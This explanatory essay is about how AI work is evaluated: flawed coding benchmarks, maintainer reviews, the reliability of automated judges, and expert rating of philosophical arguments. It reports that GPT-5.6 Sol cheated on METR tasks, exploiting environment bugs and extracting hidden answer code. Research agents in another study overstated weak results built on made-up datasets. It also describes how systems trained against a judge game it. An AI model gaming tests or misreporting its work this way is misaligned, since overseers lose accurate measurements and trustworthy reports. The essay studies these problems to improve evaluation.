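In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real software faults that engineers had already screened for quality. The auditors took 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular details of the code, so they rejected working solutions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the problem description did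 not specify.

OpenAI has an interest in showing that the tests caused its model's failures, although Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also rates the benchmark "Flawed". Choosing problems that a model had failed was a good way to find tests that reject good code, but it was likely to miss tests that accept bad code, because a model whose bad code passes seems to have solved the problem.

METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, examined the solutions that had passed. In METR's earlier, smaller study, *Research Update* (2025), agents working on 18 real tasks often wrote code that worked but was hard to use as it stood, because it was untidy or lacked proper tests. In March 2026, METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, review 296 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by five AI models. The maintainers came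 from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the pull requests had passed the benchmark's tests, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written them.

For comparison, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the software or did not fix the fault.

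The models may have been capable of writing acceptable code despite this result. Each had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks that better prompting could resolve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The maintainers' verdicts were also noisy. They rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted, though they rated those changes on average 90% of the way to being fit to merge.

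METR and OpenAI report different rates at which the tests reject good code, but their results are compatible. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. OpenAI's figure of 35.5% comes from problems that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests would be more common. The problems whose tests OpenAI found to reject good code make up about 10% of all 500, and METR's sample of 27 is too small to rule out that rate.

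A test can also pass for reasons that have nothing to do with the change. A test of a repair should fail on the old code and pass on the new. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had proposed to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. For 17 of 28, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so passing them was not evidence of an improvement. Only 18 of 30 merged changes delivered the improvement on the main workload, and 14 of 30 altered the software's behavior in ways their descriptions did not mention. A maintainer's approval is therefore not ground truth, and neither is a rejection. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected pull requests from agents reflected a clear failure by the agent. As more of this code awaits review, it becomes more tempting to treat a passed test as proof that the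 whole change is sound.

### When everyone agrees that the test was passed

An exact checker can also give a verdict that nobody disputes and still leave people unsure what the result means. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in terms of how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

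| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, though the model's work is the same in all three rows. METR considered none of the estimates a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and the long-term trend in AI abilities.

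METR's usual rule seems right for predicting how well a model does honest work. Someone measuring how well a model gets around restrictions would count the same attempts differently. Even with a rule, a person has to decide whether a particular trick was cheating or merely resourceful. METR adds that the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so the score partly depends on how clearly someone wrote the instructions.

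### Research where only the engineering is checkable

In most research, an exact checker covers less of the task. It can confirm that the code runs and that the reported numbers came out of it, but not that the experiment helps answer the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied such work using "shadow evaluations". The researchers gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further computing power for experiments. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed what the agent wrote as if it were a conference submission.

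The agents did all of the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas were close to the authors' own. But they dismissed those ideas based on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, both clear rejections.

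The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers also raised many of the objections that the human authors made later, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. So the reviewers were right about these papers, and the system still could not produce a better one. However, because every draft was bad, we can't tell from this experiment whether the same reviewers would have recognized a good one.

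The experiment covered only two papers. The authors also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same failures, so the failures are less likely to be due to one model or its set-up. They plan to test newer models.

### What better specifications remove, and what they move

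One reply is that the checkers worked and the specifications were bad. If people state the theorem correctly, write thorough tests and spell out the rules, an expert should have little left to judge.

The Erdős study gives this reply considerable support. The most common misreadings concerned conventions that Bloom's website already explained, so giving Aletheia those explanations might have prevented many of them. In the invented example, correcting nine in ten of the faulty statements would reduce the misdirected solutions from 49 to about 5, alongside about 14 useful ones. An expert also needs to correct a statement only once, by reading a few lines and the definitions behind them, and Lean can then check any number of proofs of that statement, including ones that would take months to read.

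People can also write down some of the maintainers' standards. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark by the AI company Cognition that scores code by whether a maintainer would merge it. The best model scored 13.4% on the hardest part. The benchmark's criteria let developers test for qualities that ordinary test suites miss, but experienced maintainers had to write those criteria.

Specifications also contain errors, which can be hard to remove. After finding flaws in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI encouraged others to switch to the newer SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others too lax, while some instructions left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour.

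Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the benchmark's 731 public tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would reach only 70%, so a model at 80.3% must also have passed broken tasks that made up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Lax tests would explain some of those passes. A model may also have guessed what the tests required, or seen the solutions in training.

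AI systems can help to find such errors. OpenAI used them to flag 286 suspicious tasks, and says that flaws are now much easier to detect than they were recently. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, then judged 200 of these tasks to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each task, and they judged 249 to be broken. The two groups differed most over lax tests, which the engineers reported as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers may not have been right every time, but lax tests let bad work through, and a team that left the audit to the agents might keep many of them.

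Some conditions cannot go into a formal specification. Nobody can write a Lean statement that is true only if no one has proved the theorem before, so someone has to search the literature. AI can do part of that search, and Aletheia found five published solutions that the website had missed.

In the research experiment, better specification would have fixed some faults easily. For example, both agents ignored the length limit for their papers, which a program could have enforced. It would be much harder to specify in advance that a dataset must be good enough to test the hypothesis. An expert could name the datasets and the size of effect that would count as an answer, and the agents might then do well. But by then the expert would have decided what evidence would settle the question, which is a large part of what the agents were asked to do.

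## How far can an automated judge replace an expert?

When answers can't be checked exactly, people often use an automated judge, which is cheap and can mark a thousand answers overnight. On short answers with clear criteria, the best automated judges now agree with experts about as closely as experts agree with each other. They are less reliable when a wrong answer is well written, or when the judge and the author tend to make the same mistakes. A judge that agrees well with experts may still be unable to pick the best of several good answers.

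### How a judge reaches a verdict

A basic judge is an ordinary language model with a prompt. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write it as

*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*),

where *x* is the output to evaluate, *C* is everything else in the prompt, such as the question, a rubric or a reference answer, and *ŷ* is the verdict. The verdict can therefore depend only on the prompt and on what the model learned in training. If neither contains the forty-year-old reply to an objection, the judge cannot take that reply into account.

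The judge can score outputs singly ("seven out of ten") or compare them in pairs. Comparing two objections avoids deciding what a seven means, but it doesn't show whether the better one is any good. It also takes more work, since fifty objections form 1,225 pairs. *TrustJudge* (2025) reproduces a typical prompt for comparing pairs. Its instructions are to weigh accuracy, depth and other qualities, explain the choice briefly, and then name a winner or a tie, while ignoring the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants that wrote them. The order may still affect the verdict, so a better safeguard is to ask again with the answers swapped. If the winner changes, the verdict depended on the order.

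A clear rubric makes judges more consistent. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, used judges to score emotional-support conversations. Rewriting the rubric so that judges could count specific features cut the spread between strong judges' scores by 85%, but barely helped a weak judge. Agreement on a count does not show that the counted feature makes a conversation better. A subject expert has to decide that, which takes effort. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, spent twelve weeks with a team building a chatbot for university teachers. The team wrote its rubric with teaching experts, some of whom tired of the repetitive tasks or struggled to write criteria for an AI system.

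Newer judges can look for evidence before they decide, such as by running a program, opening the files an agent changed, or searching the web. You et al. call this "Agent-as-a-Judge". It could help the philosopher a good deal, because a judge that searches journals might find the old reply.

The measured gains from gathering evidence are uneven so far. You et al. compared five judges that gather evidence with three that only reason about the text. On RM-Bench, a test of choosing between two responses, the best evidence-gathering judge scored 83.7% and the best reasoning-only judge 73.9%. On another test, JudgeBench, they scored 66.7% and 67.7%, and the other four evidence-gathering judges scored between 44.8% and 51.9%. The systems used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gathering evidence. Both tests also consist of fixed pairs of texts, so a judge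 has less to gain from looking things up. A judge that searches may also retrieve a weak source and give a verdict that looks well supported but is wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether a judge can stand in for an expert, researchers usually measure *inter-rater agreement*, meaning how often independent raters give the same verdict on the same output. The raw percentage can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert and a judge each sort 100 objections:

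| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert accepts | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Expert rejects | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 88 of the 100, which sounds good. But each of them rejects 90%, so even if the judge picked its ten at random, they would both reject about 81 and both accept about one. Chance alone would give 82% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

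κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A judge that rejected every objection would agree with the expert on 90 of them but have a kappa of 0. If the expert and the judge had each accepted half of the objections and still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76.

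### Where judges come close to experts

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence in favour of automated judges. Five language models answered 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Physicians, guided by a reference answer, marked each answer as correct or incorrect, and nine models then marked the answers in the same way. For 200 of the questions, ten physicians marked every answer.

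The physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from the smallest Gemma model and 82.9% of those from a larger one. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was slightly lower for the smallest model, at 0.618 against 0.656. Only 13.6% of that model's answers were correct, and when most answers are wrong, two graders will often agree by chance.

In the study by Philipp and colleagues, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, came very close to a typical physician. It agreed with the majority of all ten physicians at a kappa of 0.694. Each physician agreed with the majority of the other nine at an average of 0.709, and the difference is well within the margin of error. Two physicians agreed with each other at an average of 0.612, but comparing the judge's score with that figure would be unfair to the physicians, because a majority smooths out individual slips and is easier to agree with than one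 person. The choice of judge mattered a great deal, since the weakest of the nine judges reached only 0.327.

The typical physician declined to give a verdict on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Colleagues can use those abstentions to find the answers that need a second look. The two automated judges with the highest kappas gave no such warning, because they never abstained in 19,000 answers.

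Automated judges also do well at simple screening. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on 534 items with questions such as whether a reply encourages illegal behaviour or contradicts a reference. With a suitable prompt, GPT-4o and several of the larger open models agreed closely with the human labels. However, one person wrote all the labels, so it is unknown how closely a second person would have agreed with them.

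*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, gives judges a harder task. For 220 tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or a model had produced each one. Each comparison took over an hour on average. OpenAI also trained a model to make the same comparisons, and it agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time.

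The five-point difference may make the grader look closer to an expert than it is. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and two possible verdicts, and that raters make mistakes independently. Two experts who are each right with probability *q* then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71.

This gives a *q* of about 0.82. A grader that agrees with such an expert 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time, so it would make about 25 mistakes in 100 comparisons, against 18 for an expert. If the experts differ because they reasonably want different things, there is no right answer and this calculation does not apply. Even at 75% accuracy, a grader that saves an hour per comparison could be worth using for a first pass.

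Automated judges have done worse on open legal reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports on three models that were given the qualifying exam for a Polish appeal tribunal. An automated grader's marks differed substantially from those of the examining committee, made up of experienced tribunal members and judges. That study, like GDPval, used 2025 models, and current ones may do better.

### How judges go wrong

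The order and length of answers are the best-known irrelevant influences on an automated judge, and *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) lists both among the method's known limitations. Order can matter because the model processes both answers as a single text, so one has to come first. If human raters tended to choose longer answers, a model that learned from their choices may treat length as a sign of quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes more generally that judges trained on human ratings inherit the biases in those ratings. Comparing such a judge with more human ratings will not expose these biases, because the raters share them.

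An automated judge is also less reliable when it marks answers to questions it could not answer itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges mark other models' written answers to difficult questions, with no answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, which got only 41% of the same questions right in multiple-choice form. If the smaller model's written answers were no more accurate than that, the judge passed more than half of the wrong ones. The same judge passed only 67% of the answers from Llama-3.1-70B, another company's model, which got 51% right in multiple-choice form. It therefore ranked the weaker model above the stronger one.

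A reference answer can supply the knowledge that a judge lacks, but an expert usually has to write it. Without a reference answer, a judge may mark down a correct answer because it is unfamiliar, as You et al. warn. That would be a serious fault for the philosopher, who wants an objection that few people have thought of.

Goel and colleagues then asked whether judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. Good models often agree because they are usually right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The researchers therefore devised a similarity measure that, like kappa, counts only agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it. Part of this reflected real quality, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but after the researchers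 controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Training that leads a model to give a wrong answer will tend to lead a similarly trained judge to accept it, even if the judge has no preference for its own work. Philipp and colleagues found that four of five models passed their own answers more often than judges from other model families did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth passed its own answers less often, by about 4 points. A preference for familiar style could produce the same pattern, and these results cannot separate the two explanations.

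Using another company's model as the judge should help, but perhaps less each year. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. They studied models that are now old, so someone would need to repeat the measurement on current ones.

Shared mistakes also limit how much a panel of judges can improve on a single judge. If three judges are each right 75% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority verdict is right 84% of the time. If they all fail on the same outputs, the majority is still right only 75% of the time. Philipp and colleagues tried every combination of three, five or seven judges from a pool of seven. The best panel of five reached a kappa of 0.695, practically the same as Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though picking the best combination after seeing the results favours the panels.

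Running one judge several times does not replace a panel of different judges. In the study of emotional-support conversations, scores varied about fifteen times as much between different judges as between repeated runs of the same judge. A judge can also score consistently and still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had a small Llama model score 300 answers three times each. It gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.275. Because the judge was small and the answers came from a tiny, outdated model, this correlation is weak evidence about current judges.

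### The 142 clinical failures

In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026), a team that included clinicians, tested whether automated judges would reject work that experts had already failed. They took 40 rare medical cases and made five versions of each, each with fewer of the telling clues than the last. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1, a specialist medical model, diagnosed them. Two licensed physicians and two senior medical interns scored the results on seven qualities. The team then gave four judges 142 outputs that had scored 0.25 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the full case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis. A judge's score of 0.75 or more counted as approval.

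| Judge | Failures scored | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 138 | 138 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 142 | 126 | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 141 | 80 | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 142 | 68 | 47.9% |

An automated judge may approve a wrong diagnosis, even with the right one in front of it, because it finds the right one in the model's reasoning and overlooks that the final answer is different. In one case, a model's reasoning mentioned signs of pyloric atresia, a blockage at the exit of the stomach, but its final answer was duodenal atresia, a blockage in the first part of the intestine. The automated judges gave it full marks, while the human experts gave it zero. In 68.6% of GPT-4o-mini's wrong diagnoses, the correct one appeared somewhere in the reasoning. Good writing may also have helped wrong answers pass, since GPT-4o-mini's explanations stayed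 clear even when it had too few clues to get the diagnosis right.

These results are a poor guide to the best current judges. All four judges tested were small or older models, and two of them judged outputs they had partly written. The team pooled low scores on all seven qualities, so some of the 142 may have failed for weak reasoning rather than a wrong diagnosis. The set contained only failures, so it can't show how often the judges would have approved good work. A simpler design might have caught many of the errors, for example by extracting the final diagnosis and checking only whether it matched the correct one.

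The harm from false acceptance depends on how often the model being judged is wrong. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed 95% of the full cases correctly, but only 32.5% of the versions with the fewest clues. Suppose a judge passes every correct diagnosis and 47.9% of the wrong ones. About one in forty of the diagnoses it passes will be wrong on the full cases, and about half will be wrong on the versions with the fewest clues. The same judge could therefore be tolerable for routine cases but useless for difficult ones, where a doctor would most want help.

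The German study by Philipp and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in the same field, but its task was different. Its judges marked short answers as correct or incorrect, while those in *CLExEval* graded long explanations in which a fault could go unnoticed. Its best judge was also a much newer model.

### Right on average, wrong about the case in hand

An automated judge can be useful for comparing systems even if its scores for single outputs are unreliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models explain in one sentence what the speaker meant in each of 712 excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. A judge scored all of the sentences, and trained people rated 60 of them. The judge's average scores for the five models broadly followed the human ratings, but its scores on individual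 excerpts often differed from them, especially where the speaker's meaning was not literal. Han and colleagues recommend using such judges to eliminate weak models, not to replace human judgment. Because people rated only twelve sentences per model, even the averages are a somewhat uncertain basis for comparison.

Averages are easier because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers can also correct an average for errors that don't cancel. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a way to build a judge's error rates into the estimate. In the simplest version, let *m* be the share of outputs that the judge passes, and let *a* and *r* again be its rates of false acceptance and wrongful rejection. The true share of good outputs is then

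*p* = (*m* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *r*).

If a judge passes 34 objections out of 100, and both error rates are 10%, the formula gives 30 good ones. That total is right, but the judge will have passed 27 good objections and 7 bad ones, and the formula can't identify the 7. The total may be enough for a company comparing its new chatbot with the old one, but the philosopher needs to know which objections to answer. Somebody also has to measure the error rates first, on outputs that people have already marked.

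Those marks are less reliable where experts reasonably disagree. Researchers usually collect several human ratings of each output and merge them into one "gold" label. Suppose five readers out of nine think an objection is fair and four think it attacks a crude version of the view. The label becomes "fair", and a judge that rates the objection fair gets full credit, although the philosopher would have learned more from knowing about the split. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that choosing a judge by its agreement with such labels could yield one that performed up to 34% worse than a judge chosen by other methods.

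### Finding the best one

High agreement with human raters may be almost no evidence that a judge can find the best work. Suppose a judge correctly orders all 1,225 pairs among the fifty objections in the earlier example, except those among the five best, which it ranks in reverse. Only ten pairs are affected, so the judge agrees with a perfect ranking 99.2% of the time, but the objection it puts first is really the fifth best. This hardly matters if all five are excellent, but if the best is a discovery and the other four are merely competent, the judge has failed to pick the only important one. Testing this ability would require many comparisons between strong candidates by people who can tell them apart, and such people are scarce and slow. According to You and colleagues, high scores on standard tests of judges may not predict how well a judge selects from new candidates.

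Average raters add a further difficulty. An unusual piece of work may divide them, or may please only the few who know the subject well enough to see why it matters. A judge trained to match the majority will then learn to prefer something safer. (Judging philosophical critiques and cuts of film raises further problems of its own.)

Developers could try to teach a model this kind of discernment directly, by training it on records of which research ideas succeeded. Spangher and colleagues' model learned preferences in academic peer review that written criteria had missed, which gives some reason for hope. But it learned what reviewers accept, and reviewers follow fashions and have blind spots. A better test of research taste would be to give the model pairs of ideas and ask which one did better in experiments whose results appeared after its training. A model that beat experienced researchers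 at this could save laboratories a lot of wasted work.

Even this test would cover only ideas that somebody thought worth trying. Ideas that everyone rejected have no results, so neither the training nor the test could show whether any would have worked. The model might become very good at choosing between conventional projects and still reject an unconventional one that would open up a new field.

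### What happens when the judge becomes the target

A judge that works well on ordinary outputs can stop working once people use it to select or train them. Suppose each candidate's score is its true quality plus the judge's error, that the two are independent, and that both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A system draws some candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. That candidate will tend to be good, but the judge will also tend to have overrated it. Here are its expected score and quality, measured from the average candidate:

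| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100, with three times the spread in the judge's error | 7.9 | 0.8 |

In the first two rows, having more candidates to choose from produces a better winner, although half of the winner's apparent advantage is error in the judge's score. The last row shows what can happen after a model has learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The candidates then differ mainly in how well they do this, so the winner's score more than doubles while its true quality falls by more than half.

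An automated judge might give slightly higher marks to a chatbot's objections when they cite well-known philosophers. This does little harm while the chatbot cites them only when relevant. If its developers train it on the judge's scores, it will learn to cite them everywhere, and citations will no longer indicate quality. You et al. warn that using verdicts as rewards can reinforce a judge's systematic errors. This doesn't always happen. In the study by Kirgis et al., repeated revision never gained the AI reviewers' approval, but the agents were only revising drafts and had not been trained against the reviewers.

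When a judge's scores are used to select or train a system's outputs, those scores would rise whether or not the work was improving. A second judge helps only if it makes different errors, and the results of Goel and colleagues suggest that it may not. It is safer to have experts mark a sample that played no part in the selection or training. The experts need to keep drawing new samples, because if developers keep adjusting the system until it does well on the same few dozen expert-marked examples, it ends up tuned to those examples as well.

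## Who can say which of two arguments is better?

Having experts mark a sample of a system's work helps only if experts can mark that kind of work. Trained people can rate arguments fairly consistently, even when they disagree about the conclusion, but it takes them a while. This suggests that a verdict on an objection can reflect more than which side the reader is on, even on a subject like blame, which philosophers have argued about for centuries without settling. Picking whichever argument feels most convincing is much less safe than relying on trained raters.

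### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a *conceptual* question as one that people can make progress on by considering arguments, even though nobody can realistically obtain ground truth about it or point to a widely accepted method for resolving it. Whether people have free will is a conceptual question, but whether a chemical causes cancer is not, because scientists largely agree on how to find out. Many questions are only partly conceptual. For example, mathematicians can prove that a set of conditions on voting rules is inconsistent, but whether those conditions capture fairness is conceptual.

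Their main thesis is that arguments on such questions are easier to evaluate than conclusions, especially when the reader can see what an argument is responding to. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, roughly the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Bob could object that our moral intuitions about some cases depend on more than consequences, or that the theory breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that the first objection is more central and that the second is harder to answer. They can also agree that the second hardly matters if Alice limited her theory to finite cases.

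Cooper and colleagues point out that few large philosophical debates have ended, but both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks teach those arguments. This is fairly weak evidence that people can agree on how good an argument is, since they can agree that it deserves discussion without agreeing on whether it works. The dataset is a better test. It contains 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety, and 951 critiques of them, about half written by AI models. Six people produced 1,458 ratings, each scoring one critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

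The two most important dimensions of a critique are centrality, which is how much the position depends on the claims under attack, and strength, which is how far the critique refutes those claims. Suppose a position gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, either of which would be enough, and each is 50% likely to hold. The conclusion is then 75% likely. A critique that completely refutes one reason has a strength of 1, but it lowers the conclusion's probability only to 50%, a fall of one third, so its centrality is about 1/3. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes.

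The product of centrality and strength is more reliable than either score alone. One critique in the dataset attacks approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like. One rater gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. They divided the credit differently between the two scores, but the products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall.

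Under the rubric, an appeal to authority such as "most philosophers reject this view" gets no credit for strength. Raters also shouldn't lower a critique's score because they have seen it before, so the philosopher couldn't tell from a high score whether an objection is new.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that premises about what *is* the case can never, on their own, establish what anybody *ought* to do. One position in the dataset offers this argument as a counterexample:

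1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and both premises look descriptive. The first is that somebody holds a certain belief, and the second is that her beliefs are true.

One critique replies that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The word does appear there, but only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could still accept premise 1 after asking Aunt Dahlia for her opinion. Similarly, "Tom believes that the moon is made of cheese" can be true whatever the moon is made of.

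Another critique, which succeeds, is that the "ought" is in premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, and she believes that Bertie has an obligation, then he has one. Someone who denies all obligations must therefore reject premise 2, unless Aunt Dahlia has no moral beliefs, in which case premise 1 is false. Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00.

The experts and Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated the failed critique as follows:

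| Dimension | What it measures | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on what the critique attacks | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes what it attacks | 0 to 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 to 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what it means | 1.00 | 1.0 |
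| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument | 0 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one point | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 |

Opus 4 matched the experts on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, and differed only on whether the critique was right. In its written reasoning, it noted that premise 1 describes a belief, but then claimed that the belief's content "smuggles in" an "ought". It called this a well-known fallacy, so it may have recognized a familiar kind of reply without checking that it fitted this argument.

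This was one of Opus 4's largest errors on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues consider it a fairly typical model failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. Showing a model examples first could make it reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these failures.

### How closely the experts agree

Cooper and colleagues compared raters by taking a weighted average of the gaps between the raters' scores on each dimension, where 0 means identical ratings. Emery Cooper, the main rater, and Caspar Oesterheld differed by 0.139 on average across the 209 critiques they both rated. Two other raters differed from Cooper by 0.151 and 0.159. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from her by 0.208 on comparable critiques.

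They also ran a closer test on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing one another's scores. The raters then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, and were told not to change a score merely because others disagreed. Their initial ratings differed from the final average by 0.081 to 0.127, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5, and their final ratings were within 0.07 of that average. The comparison with GPT-5 slightly favors the people, because their own scores went into the average.

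Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read the position or the critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail. As the main thesis predicts, after discussion they largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though some accepted its conclusion and others rejected it.

Three large disagreements remained after the meetings, and one of them shows a problem for the thesis. The position was that lack of money doesn't make anyone less free, because only active interference by other people can do that. The critique was that it would be odd to call a person whose government removed their legs at birth unfree to walk, but not a person born without legs. Overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78 because the raters differed on how compelling the comparison was. People's intuitions about such a case tend to match their view of the conclusion, so rating the argument comes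 close to rating the conclusion again. The philosopher should expect this problem, since the best-known objections to her view are imagined cases in which somebody could not have acted otherwise and still seems to deserve blame.

Raters also had to decide how much of the existing debate to take into account. One position in the dataset says that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique of this position relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody in particular. The critique is fairly strong at face value, but there are well-known arguments against that view, and a rater who counts them will score the critique lower. The raters tried to strike a balance, but not always the same one. The philosopher faces the same choice when she knows of an old reply to an objection.

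*The Counterexample Game* (2026) found a similar result on a related task, in which people and models judged counterexamples to proposed definitions of concepts. Trained people sometimes disagreed about what makes a good counterexample, but judgments converged significantly overall.

Rating a short position and critique took 5 to 15 minutes on average, and some took more than half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the post announcing the dataset. At that rate, the philosopher's fifty objections would take her about 4 to 12.5 hours, and she might need to read them twice. When Cooper rechecked her ratings in the closer test, their average distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Cooper could also see the best model judges' verdicts while rechecking, but they seemed to help much less than the second look did.

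Cooper rated 946 of the dataset's 951 critiques, so a model scores well mostly by matching one person's judgments. She and her colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. The raters could not see who had written a critique, but they could often tell when a model had, and the model-written critiques were more often weak. A judge could therefore score well by recognizing a model's style, without understanding the argument.

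### How well models rank arguments

Suppose an expert scores three objections to the same position: A gets 0.9, B gets 0.8 and C gets 0.1. They form three pairs, with differences of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.7. For each pair that a judge puts in the wrong order, Cooper and colleagues count the difference between the expert's scores as the error. They then divide the total by the number of pairs. For some possible rankings, this gives:

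| Judge's ranking, best first | Pairs in the wrong order | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | None | 0 |
| B, A, C | A and B | 0.1 / 3 = 0.03 |
| A, C, B | B and C | 0.7 / 3 = 0.23 |
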